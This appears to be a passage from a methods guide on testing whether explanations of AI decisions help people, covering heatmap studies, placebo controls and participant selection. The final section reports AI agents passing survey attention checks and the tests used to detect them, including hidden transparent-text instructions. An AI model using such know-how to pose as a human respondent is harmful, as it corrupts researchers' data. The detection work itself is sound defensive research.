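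In practice, each participant belongs to only one group, so nobody provides both probabilities. The experimenter takes the logarithm of the probability that each participant gave to the system's actual answer, averages these logarithms within each group and subtracts the control group's average:

gain = mean of log₂ *p* (explanation group) − mean of log₂ *p* (control group).

Participants get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate. But someone who gives the system's answer a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty. Experimenters can avoid this by allowing only probabilities from 1% to 99%. Even then, a participant who gives the system's answer 1% scores 5.6 bits worse than one who gives it 50%, and a few reckless answers can decide the result of a small study. It is safest to report accuracy as well, which the experiments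 below measure.

### Testing six kinds of heatmap

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, by Colin, Fel and colleagues, reports the most thorough early test of heatmaps. The researchers collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid each $1.40 for five to eight minutes. They excluded people who failed a practice session, a quiz or an attention check, which left 723, or about 30 in each of eight groups for each of three tasks.

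The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves. The researchers had trained it on biased pictures, so it relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. The third distinguished kit foxes from red foxes in pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. It often confused the two, and the researchers wanted to see whether heatmaps would help people understand why. They balanced right and wrong outputs in the animal tasks but not in the leaf task, because they didn't expect participants to know any botany.

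Six groups saw heatmaps, each from a different method. Saliency marks the pixels the classifier's output is most sensitive to, and SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the picture. Occlusion covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how the output changes. Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from the network's internal activity. The other two methods, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, also start from the output's sensitivity to each pixel. A seventh group saw no explanation. The eighth saw an uninformative heatmap, which marked the parts of the picture that stand out visually, regardless of the classifier.

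By the time of the three tests, participants had seen 5, 10 and 15 examples. Colin and colleagues defined the usefulness of an explanation after *K* examples as

Utility-*K* = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(*x*) = *f*(*x*)).

Here *f*(*x*) is the classifier's answer for a new picture *x*, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(*x*) is the prediction of someone who studied *K* examples with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(*x*) is the prediction of someone who studied the same examples without explanations. The formula is the ratio of accuracies described above. For Grad-CAM in the husky task, the ratio is 77.6/55.7 ≈ 1.39 after the first session, 85.7/66.2 ≈ 1.29 after the second and 84.1/62.9 ≈ 1.34 after the third.

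The researchers combined the sessions into one overall Utility score. Bold marks scores significantly better than no explanation:

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
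| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Only SmoothGrad helped significantly in two tasks, and no method helped with the foxes. Saliency was among the least useful methods for huskies and wolves but among the best for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that its speckled maps suit fine details, such as the veins of a leaf, but make it hard to see that the whole background matters. Grad-CAM has the opposite problem, because its maps are too coarse to pick out a vein. A developer who had tested these methods only on huskies and wolves would have chosen Grad-CAM, which might have helped less on other tasks.

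The time people took did not reveal which heatmaps were useful. Across the three tasks, the researchers found no trend linking the two.

### Faithfulness metrics and usefulness

Colin and colleagues also checked whether computed measures of faithfulness could have predicted these results. Their main measure, Deletion, removes the pixels that a heatmap ranks as most important and records how far the classifier's score falls. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall steeply. Heatmaps that did well on this measure were no more useful to people, and if there was any relationship, it was weakly negative. In the husky and leaf tasks, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful.

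Faithfulness may still be important. The comparison covers only six methods and three tasks, and deletion is an imperfect measure. A picture with pixels missing may look unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the score can fall for that reason alone. Still, the result counts against using such a metric as a substitute for a test on people.

The researchers considered two other reasons why heatmaps failed with the foxes. The better candidate was that the regions highlighted for the two species looked much alike under every method. A heatmap can show that a fox's ears influenced the answer, but not whether pointed or rounded ears count towards "kit fox". In the husky task, by contrast, people could see that one animal stood on snow and the other on grass. Complexity did not seem to explain the failure, since the fox heatmaps were no more complicated than the others. Similarity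 is a plausible explanation, but the foxes were the only task in which all the methods failed, and they may have been unusual in other ways.

### Showing what matters as well as where

In his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) concluded from these results that heatmaps can reveal simple biases but help little in harder cases. He therefore turned to concept-based explanations, which are meant to show what a classifier has detected as well as where. One such method, CRAFT, extracts recurring visual concepts from a model and estimates how important each one is.

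*VisionLogic* (2025) used a version of Colin and colleagues' design to test its own new method alongside CRAFT and an older concept method, ACE. The new method finds internal features that drive the classifier's answer, then blurs parts of the picture to locate the region that activates each feature. After screening, 465 people remained. The leaf pictures were no longer available, so the study used pictures of otters and beavers instead.

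| Utility | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

With huskies and wolves, people who saw the new explanations did significantly better than every other group. With otters and beavers, they did significantly better than the ACE and CRAFT groups, but not significantly better than the control group, which saw no explanation. That last comparison had little chance of showing a benefit, because only 18 people saw the new explanations and the control group averaged 89%, so even perfect predictions would have given a Utility of only 1.12.

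Again, none of the three methods helped people predict the classifier's answers about the foxes. But in this experiment people predicted 84% to 89% of those answers correctly without any explanation, compared with about 60% in the original. Perhaps the classifier was right more often on the new pictures, or its mistakes were easier to foresee. Either way, the two fox results are not directly comparable, and explanations had less room to help in the newer experiment.

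Tomczyk and colleagues also tested a method that explains pictures by their parts, this time with a classifier that computes its answer from separate parts of a bird. Participants who saw these explanations correctly predicted the classifier's answers 51.5% of the time, compared with 46.5%, 38.4% and 33.3% for three rival methods. The pilot had no group without explanations, so all four methods could have been useless or even harmful. Two of the rival explanations came from different classifiers, whose answers may have been harder to predict. To compare explanations fairly, an experimenter should have people predict the same system's answers throughout, or give each system its own control group.

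### Hase and Bansal's earlier design

Hase and Bansal had each participant predict the same cases before and after seeing explanations. Their forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They returned to the 16 examples, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the same new cases again.

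The score was the change in accuracy between the second and fourth phases. Comparing each person with themselves removes the effect of differences in ability between groups, which matters in a study with few participants. Hase and Bansal also required an answer for every case. If participants can skip cases, a rule that is accurate but rarely applies looks better than it should.

The researchers tested 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 responses, about half from the forward test and half from a counterfactual test. One model classified movie reviews, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw explanations from LIME, a method that gives rules, one that shows a similar known case, one that shows step by step which changes would flip the output, and a combination of all four.

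In the forward test, accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points with LIME. For the other methods, the change ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 0.9. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the margins of error were around 9 to 12 points, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect. When the researchers pooled both types of test, LIME did significantly improve predictions about income, by 11.3 points. The only other significant result was in the counterfactual test. With 20 comparisons, we might expect about one to be significant by chance even if no explanation worked.

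Participants' ratings did not show which explanations were useful. People rated the combination among the best, but it improved accuracy by only 0.3 points for income.

Colin and colleagues had two main criticisms of this design. The first is that participants always made predictions without explanations before they made them with explanations, so they may improve because they have studied the examples twice and seen the test cases before. The design can't rule out this effect of practice, although Hase and Bansal write that any improvement must come from the explanations. A group that studied the examples twice without explanations would have solved this. Colin and colleagues instead assigned different people to each condition, which also lets later researchers add a new method without repeating the whole experiment.

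Their other criticism is that Hase and Bansal showed the true labels during the study phase, which could bias participants. This seems less serious, because the labels were there in both study phases and so can't by themselves explain a change between the two rounds of predictions. Still, participants don't need the true labels to predict a model's answers, and the labels may distract them from what the model does.

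### Prediction and understanding

One objection to forward simulation is that people can predict a system's outputs without understanding it. An applicant who blames her age when the model used the size of her loan may still predict many of its decisions correctly. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that some people who accurately predicted a simulated AI's outputs described the wrong pattern when asked what it used.

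Colin and colleagues reply that people who understand a system's rules should be able to apply them to new cases. On this view, correct prediction is necessary for understanding but doesn't prove it. If people who read the bank's letters predict its decisions no better than people who didn't, the letters probably haven't taught them how the bank decides.

Even as a minimum, this has limits. A programmer may understand exactly how a chess program works and still be unable to predict its next move, because nobody can do the calculations by hand. An explanation may also apply to only one case. Cora learns from her letter that a smaller loan would not have helped, which is useful to her even if it doesn't let her predict decisions about her neighbours. Before running a forward test, the experimenter should check that the explanations, if understood correctly, imply answers to the test cases.

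To check whether participants predicted well because they understood the system, the experimenter can also ask them, after the last prediction, to write down the rule they used. Coders can then compare that rule with what is known about the system. The husky task would suit this well, because the researchers knew that the classifier relied on the background. A participant who predicted well and wrote "snow means wolf" would have found the bias, while one who predicted well but wrote about the shape of the muzzle would probably have been lucky.

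## Choosing what the control group sees

Suppose people who read the bank's letters predict 70% of its new decisions correctly, while a control group predicts 60%. If the control group saw the earlier decisions without letters, the difference may come from the reasons in the letters or from the extra minute people spent reading about each case. If the control group instead read equally long letters that contained no information about the model, reading time is no longer a likely cause, and the same difference in scores would show that the reasons themselves helped.

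### The options

A control group can do the task with no AI at all. For example, a bank could have some loan officers judge applications unaided while others see the model's recommendation and an explanation for it. If the second group made fewer mistakes, the bank would know that the recommendation and explanation together helped, but not whether the explanation was needed. This comparison helps a bank decide whether to use the model. It makes little sense for forward simulation, because people who have never seen the system's decisions can only guess what it will decide.

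Showing the control group the AI's output without an explanation lets researchers separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the recommendation. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) cites a review that found only nine suitable studies among hundreds, partly because studies had to measure how well people do without AI. In those nine, adding explanations to the AI's output did not significantly improve people's classifications.

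Another option is to show the control group a placebo explanation. The bank's placebo letter might read, "We refused your application because our assessment of your details led to a refusal." Colin and colleagues used an uninformative heatmap in the same way for pictures.

The experimenter can also shuffle real explanations, so that Cora gets a letter meant for someone else. This keeps the wording and length the same on average, and nobody has to invent a convincing placebo. But shuffled letters can still inform or mislead readers. If many of them mention age, readers can learn that the model uses age. If Cora's letter cites a large debt she doesn't have, readers may learn something false, and the real letters could then do better only because the shuffled ones did harm. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used explanations from other cases as a control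 in a test on forecasts of a household's electricity use. Any text raised confidence, even if it came from another case, but the real explanations did not improve accuracy. The judges were two language models, so this is only weak evidence of how people would react.

Comparing two explanation methods shows which one works better, but both could be worse than no explanation. Comparing a method with explanations produced by people, the demanding baseline that Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest, has the same limitation. Pafla and colleagues collected 156 human explanations for answers to questions about a text, some in prose and some as highlighted words. In an experiment with 136 people, they compared these explanations with ChatGPT's and with two kinds of computed heatmap. Participants found the human highlighting more helpful than the heatmaps. Yet people in two control conditions without explanations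 scored higher than people who saw the human highlighting, although the differences in scores were not significant. The AI was right only half the time, so people who distrusted it had an advantage.

To compare two formats, such as a table and a paragraph, the experimenter gives both groups the same facts. To test whether a gain comes from extra time, the experimenter can have the control group look at each decision for as long as people usually take to read the letter.

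| What the control group sees | What a difference between the groups can show |
|---|---|
| No AI | The effect of the output and the explanation together |
| The output alone | The effect of adding an explanation, including any extra time and attention |
| The output alone, for an equal time | The effect of the explanation beyond the extra time |
| A placebo explanation | The effect of the explanation's content |
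| An explanation of another case | The effect of matching the explanation to the case |
| A rival method's explanation | Which method works better |
| A human-written explanation | How the system's explanations compare with people's |
| The same information in another form | The effect of the form |

### Placebo explanations

The placebo condition comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. The experimenter either gave no reason, said "because I'm in a rush", or said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who wants to use a photocopier. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

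| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but no better than giving no reason for big ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the form of a request without attending to its content, but start paying attention when agreeing would take some effort.

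Each percentage is based on only 15 to 25 people, and one of the two experimenters knew the hypotheses. A statistician's blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), criticises popular accounts that leave out the big favours. When big and small favours are combined, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one. The gain from the empty reason is 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984) reports further photocopier experiments, with some different reasons, that did not reproduce the result. In one of them, fewer people gave way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt ill, so they must have been listening to the reasons.

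A placebo group is useful even if the photocopier effect is weak. If empty explanations do nothing, the placebo group will score about the same as a group without explanations, and learning this requires only some extra participants.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues applied the design to AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They built a mock-up of an app that recommends meals and asked 30 people to use it to plan a diet for their mother, who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebo explanations, one of which said the app asked for personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw real explanations, which mentioned calculating calories and nutritional values and gave the system's certainty.

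Four people chose the salad in each of the groups that saw real or placebo explanations, and nobody did in the group that saw none. Eight of the ten people who saw placebo explanations agreed that they understood how the app had processed the data, compared with six who saw real explanations and two who saw none. Real explanations did better than placebos on two questions, which asked whether people trusted the algorithm and its recommendations and whether the explanations had made its workings more understandable. The median answer to both was 5 out of 5 with real explanations and 4 with placebos.

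The study compared two groups of only ten people, all with a background in IT. If the placebo text made no difference, the four people who chose salad would all end up in the same group about 9% of the time. The study also didn't test whether participants could predict the app's recommendations.

The placebo also gave people a reason to choose the salad, even though it revealed nothing about how the algorithm works. It promised that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and all four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. If a test measures whether people follow the AI's advice, the placebo shouldn't praise the advice unless the other groups see the same praise.

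A placebo should match the real explanation in length, layout and timing. The experimenter can show the placebo to a few people beforehand to check that it doesn't help them predict the system's output.

### How the verdict depends on the comparison

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared real explanations with placebo explanations and with no explanation, in an experiment on when to claim Social Security, the US public pension. People who claim later get larger monthly payments but for fewer years, so the best age depends on how long they live. For a couple, it can also depend on the difference between their entitlements. The experiment took the best ages from an online calculator and counted them as correct, so learning to do the task was the same as learning to predict the system.

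The researchers recruited 189 people online and assigned 63 to each group. Everyone worked through up to ten practice cases and saw the best ages after each. In one case, the real explanation was that the person had a long lifespan and should claim later to increase the monthly payments. The placebo for the same case just stated that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. All three groups then chose ages for ten new cases without explanations and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

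| Average error, in years | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

The difference between real explanations and none has two parts:

real − none = (real − placebo) + (placebo − none)

−0.35 = −0.53 + 0.18

The estimates suggest that the content of the real explanations reduced the error by 0.53 years, and that having an explanation at all increased it by 0.18 years. The increase could easily be due to chance (*p* = .4672). The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if *p* is below .05.

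Real explanations were significantly better than placebos (*p* = .0025) but not significantly better than no explanation (*p* = .0733). With the same explanations and readers, the researchers would have reported a clear success if their only control had been the placebo group, but an inconclusive result if it had been the no-explanation group.

The choice of outcome also matters. The bonus for each answer fell by a quarter for every year of error, so all answers that were off by four years or more earned nothing. Measured by bonuses, real explanations were significantly better than both placebos (*p* = .0075) and no explanation (*p* = .0362). Either measure can be reasonable, as long as the experimenter chooses one before seeing the results.

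The result for satisfaction was different again, with people about equally satisfied with the AI agent whether it gave real or placebo explanations. A statistical test ruled out a difference of half a point or more on a seven-point scale (*p* = .048). However, only one of the three statements behind this score was about the explanations, while the others were about enjoying the agent and working with it. When people rated how much the explanations had helped them, the results established neither a difference nor equivalence.

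Shymanski and colleagues also conclude that the placebo and no-explanation groups performed equivalently on the test, because their average errors differed by less than half a year. That margin is larger than the estimated benefit of real explanations over none, which was 0.35 years, so two groups could differ by that entire benefit and still count as equivalent.

An earlier experiment by the same team shows how a difference in procedure can distort the comparison. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught people chess tactics. One placebo explanation was "This move is the most advantageous," while the real one was that the move attacked the king and a rook at once. Again, people given real explanations scored significantly better on the test than those given placebos, but not significantly better than those given no explanation. During practice, most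 of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, so only people without explanations could play without interruption. The researchers suspect that the interruptions annoyed the other groups and hid some of the benefit of the explanations. Adding the same pauses for the control group would have removed this difference.

### Giving both groups the same information

Developers often hope that people will understand an explanation better if they can interact with it, for example by moving sliders to see what would change the output. Testing the effect of interaction itself requires information parity, meaning that both groups have access to the same information. Otherwise, someone who moves sliders for ten minutes may see 50 examples while someone with a printed page sees one, and the slider users may understand the system better just because they saw more.

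*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 64 students in Karlsruhe. The students had 30 minutes to find out how a classifier used five numbers, labelled only A to E so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In all three groups, they could pick any of ten cases and click a button as often as they liked, getting ten counterfactuals each time. One group used sliders to control which numbers were more likely to change. For the second group, the system set the sliders at random, and for the third, the settings stayed fixed.

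| Average | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration (cases picked plus sets generated) | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |
| Test of understanding, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

Students who controlled the sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they understood the classifier no better and were more frustrated. This suggests that some of the benefits reported for interactive explanations may have come from extra information. But with about 21 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, and the task may have been too easy to reveal one.

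The groups were also imperfectly matched in what they saw. Everyone had access to similar material, but students who clicked more saw more of it. Students with fixed settings couldn't exclude a number from the changes, so they may have seen less varied examples. A stricter design would pair each slider user with someone in the control group and show both the same counterfactuals in the same order. Only the slider user would have chosen them, so a difference in understanding would be due to having the choice.

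When testing written explanations, it also matters that both groups get the same information. In their main comparison, Lukassen and colleagues gave both groups the same figures and added a prose explanation of them for only one. They avoided comparing prose alone with a control that had no figures, because the prose repeated the figures and would have given one group extra information. Likewise, if a bank wants to know whether a letter is better than a table, both must state that Cora's age counted against her and that a smaller loan would not have helped.

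### Expectations about AI

People may also do better, or think they have, simply because they believe an AI is helping them. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) tested this with word puzzles and an AI that did not exist. In one experiment, with 255 people after screening, one group read that the puzzles would become easier or harder in response to their mistakes. Another read that an AI would adjust the difficulty by analysing their faces and heart rates through a webcam, and a control group expected no adjustment. All three groups got the same puzzles. The group told that the puzzles responded to mistakes had higher expectations of their performance than the control group, and afterwards also rated their performance higher. The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating. In another experiment, 100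 people solved puzzles both with and without the supposed webcam AI, and they rated their performance higher with it. Neither experiment found a significant effect on the number of errors.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, did find a very small effect on performance. They attached electrodes to participants' fingers and told them that an AI would use their stress levels to adapt the pace of a letter-recognition task. When people believed the AI was on, they responded in 604 milliseconds on average, compared with 611 when they believed it was off, and were right 90.1% of the time instead of 89.4%. Half the participants had read that the AI would worsen their performance and increase their stress, but this made no clear difference, and on average people still expected the AI to help.

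Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* that many studies may have been skewed in favour of AI systems. The evidence for such a skew is better for ratings than for performance, since a gain of seven milliseconds would not matter in most tests of explanations. Even the effect on ratings is inconsistent. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports that people expected to do better with a computer mouse labelled as AI-supported, but neither their measured performance nor their later ratings of it improved.

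A sham system can control for these expectations. The experimenter describes the AI to both groups in the same way, but gives one group a working version and the other a sham. Both groups then have the same expectations, at least at the start, and a difference in their results shows the effect of what the system does. Comparing the sham group with a group that has no system measures the effect of the expectations.

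In a test of explanations, both groups usually see output from the same AI, so their expectations of the AI should be similar. But people who know they are getting a new kind of explanation may try harder or rate it more generously. To avoid this, the experimenter can give everyone the same introduction and not describe either version as new or improved. A placebo explanation serves as the sham treatment. It also helps to ask participants before the test how well they expect to do, and afterwards whether they believed what they were told. In the experiment by Kloft and colleagues, only 27 of 64 people said they had fully believed it. If a study deceives participants, the researchers should tell them so at the end and let them withdraw their data, as Kosch and colleagues did.

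### Separate groups or repeated measures

Most of the designs so far put each person in only one group. In a repeated-measures design, such as Hase and Bansal's, each person does the task under both conditions.

Besides removing differences in ability from the comparison, this saves participants. Let σ² be the variance of the scores, which measures how much they vary between people, and let ρ be the correlation between a person's scores in the two conditions. With *N* people in total, the variance of the estimated effect is

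4σ²/*N* with two equal groups, and

2σ²(1 − ρ)/*N* with repeated measures.

To get equally precise estimates, a test with separate groups needs 2/(1 − ρ) times as many people as one that measures each person in both conditions, where ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores. If ρ is 0.5, the factor is four, so a test that needs 50 people with repeated measures needs 200 with separate groups. The saving in time is smaller, because each of the 50 people does the task twice.

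But people may improve with practice or get tired during an experiment. In the experiment by Kloft and colleagues, average response times fell from 619 milliseconds in the first half to 596 in the second. This 23-millisecond gain was more than three times the effect of the supposed AI.

The researchers dealt with the effect of practice by counterbalancing, which means half the participants start with one condition and half with the other. Suppose the sham AI saves seven milliseconds, practice saves 23, and the two effects add up. People who use the sham AI last will appear to gain 7 + 23 = 30 milliseconds from it. People who use it first will appear to lose 23 − 7 = 16 milliseconds. The average of +30 and −16 is +7, the true effect.

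Counterbalancing the order of conditions cancels out practice effects only if practice helps equally in both orders, and explanations can easily make it help more in one. Someone who learns from heatmaps that a classifier relies on snow still knows it when the heatmaps are removed. If that person does the control condition last, this knowledge will raise their control score, and the experiment will underestimate how much the heatmaps helped. People who start without heatmaps have no such knowledge to carry over, so counterbalancing doesn't remove the bias.

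One solution is to use a different system in each condition, such as one classifier for dogs and another for leaves. One system may be easier to predict than the other, so the experimenter has to vary which system comes with explanations as well as the order of the conditions, which makes four versions of the test. People who see both conditions may still guess which one the researchers hope will do better.

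Separate groups are therefore safer for measuring what people learn from an explanation. Repeated measures suit questions where little carries over from one condition to the next, such as how long people take to find a fact in a table or a paragraph, if the facts differ each time.

### The case for a plain no-explanation group

Researchers who want to show that an explanation's content matters need a placebo or something similar as the control. A bank deciding whether to add reasons to its refusal letters needs a different comparison, because its alternative is usually a letter without reasons. If real reasons work better than placebos but no better than a plain refusal, sending them may not be worth the effort.

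A placebo can also make an explanation look better than it is. In both experiments by Shymanski and colleagues, the placebo group had the worst average result on the test, though not significantly worse than the no-explanation group. Empty text may distract people or give them false confidence. If so, part of a real explanation's advantage over a placebo comes from the harm the placebo does.

Extra time and attention make it harder for a researcher to isolate the effect of content, but the bank may welcome them. If a reason makes applicants slow down and read the decision properly, that benefit will also occur outside the experiment, as long as customers read the letter as carefully as paid participants do. The measured effect includes this benefit when the control group sees the plain letter, but a placebo mostly removes it.

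When the law or company policy already requires some explanation, the control group should see the current one, because that is what people would get without the new one. An experimenter with enough participants can add a placebo group to find out why the new explanation works. But with 180 people, adding a third group reduces each group from 90 to 60. If that makes the groups too small, a test meant to guide a decision should leave out the placebo group and keep the group that sees what people would otherwise get.

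## Choosing participants, cases and tasks

A test's result applies to people like its participants and cases like the ones they saw. If the bank tests its refusal letters on computer science students, it learns how those students read them. To find out whether Cora would understand the letters, it needs participants who apply for loans, including some who find official letters hard to read. If the explanation will appear beside a recommendation on a loan officer's screen, the participants should be loan officers.

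### Who takes part in published studies

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 articles reporting 121 user studies. The studies had between 3 and 680 participants, and 81 had fewer than 100. Only 34 studies reported what participants knew about AI, 57 reported what they knew about the subject, and 61 didn't give participants' ages.

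Healthcare studies are smaller still. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025), the 82 studies had 34.5 participants on average, and about half of the quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Participants had medical training in 75 of the studies. That makes sense for tools that doctors will use, but only three studies looked at how people with a particular condition responded to the explanations. The review had already excluded 18 papers because the participants lacked relevant knowledge, for instance when people without medical training evaluated breast cancer predictions.

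### How background changes the reading

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, showed the same videos to 96 students on an AI course and 53 online workers who reported knowing nothing about programming or AI. In the videos, three robots crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made the same moves and differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another just announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed the numerical values its algorithm gave to the possible moves, without labels. Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including understandability and intelligence.

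The students ranked the robot that gave reasons above the one that announced its moves on all five qualities, while the online workers showed a clear preference for it only on friendliness. There were fewer workers, which made differences in their rankings harder to detect, but a direct comparison also showed a difference between the groups, with the workers ranking the announcing robot significantly higher than the students did on every quality. The students viewed the robot that displayed numbers more favourably than the workers did, and thought it more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, although nobody had told them what the numbers meant. Reactions like these could easily mislead a developer who tries out an explanation on colleagues.

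These rankings measure impressions, so they don't show which group understood the robots better. The groups also differed in more than their knowledge of AI, since one was made up of undergraduates at a single university and the other of online workers.

### Screening, checks and pay

Ehsan and colleagues separated their two groups using a short knowledge test, participants' ratings of their own knowledge and a question about AI classes. They tried these on ten people from each group before setting the cut-offs. Students needed at least four of the five points on the test. They averaged 4.73, and the other group averaged 0.91. A bank could screen participants similarly by asking whether they have applied for a loan in the past five years and whether they have worked in lending.

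Screening questions shouldn't reveal which answers qualify, because some people will say whatever gets them into a paid study. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes social networks where people exchange tips on getting into surveys, and posts offering survey workers' identification numbers for sale. Some answers that look like a bot's come from people abroad who speak little English, and their answers would make a clear explanation look unclear.

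A comprehension check can show whether participants understood the instructions, for example that they should predict the bank's decision and not say who deserves a loan. The check should come before participants are randomly assigned to the two groups, and it should ask nothing about the explanation. If the experimenter drops everyone who misunderstood the explanation, it will look clear because only people who understood it remain, and the two groups will no longer be comparable.

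Paying participants for accuracy gives them a reason to think. In forward simulation, the bonus must reward matching the system's answer even when that answer is wrong. The size of the bonus matters too. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which surveyed laypeople and lawyers, paid about 500 online participants roughly $12 an hour and raffled two $100 gift cards among those who answered correctly. If 400 people had qualified, each chance of winning would have been worth 50 cents. Paying a few cents for each correct prediction costs about the same and rewards everyone who predicts correctly.

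### Participants who answer with AI

Experimenters have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to tick "disagree", to catch people who click without reading. Passing them no longer shows that a participant is human. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks.

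How often agents take part in real studies is a separate question. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that an agent on a platform such as Prolific, which recruits participants for researchers, would also have to build a credible account history and evade the platform's monitoring. One coauthor works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

The best estimates come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people in person, and kept the five that worked best. One detects unnatural typing and pasting. The others include instructions in transparent text, which an agent can read but a person can't see, and questions meant to expose superhuman abilities. They then ran the tests on seven platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents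 on each.

| Source of participants | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in their answers. An agent whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them evaded detection. However, it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run to earn a $1 payment. The comparison with people tested in person also showed that some checks were bad, because more than 16% of real people failed them.

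A study funded by Prolific found less of a problem. Its detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine the tool. Both studies found the most suspect responses on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

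People who ask a chatbot for help with a few answers are harder to catch. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded what 250 people copied and pasted during a survey about drones. They flagged anyone who admitted using AI, pasted an answer to every open question, or copied a passage from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, but they couldn't confirm who had used AI. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though people also do that for innocent reasons.

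Countermeasures help to varying degrees:

- **Asking people not to use AI.** In Xu and Malkin's experiment, the flagged share on Prolific fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group this could be chance. The request also stopped some agents. Claude refused to complete the survey in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's agent completed it in seven of 30.
- **Blocking paste.** On Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing people to paste and recording when they do.
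- **Video checks.** *Generative Gap Filling* cites a study by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents.
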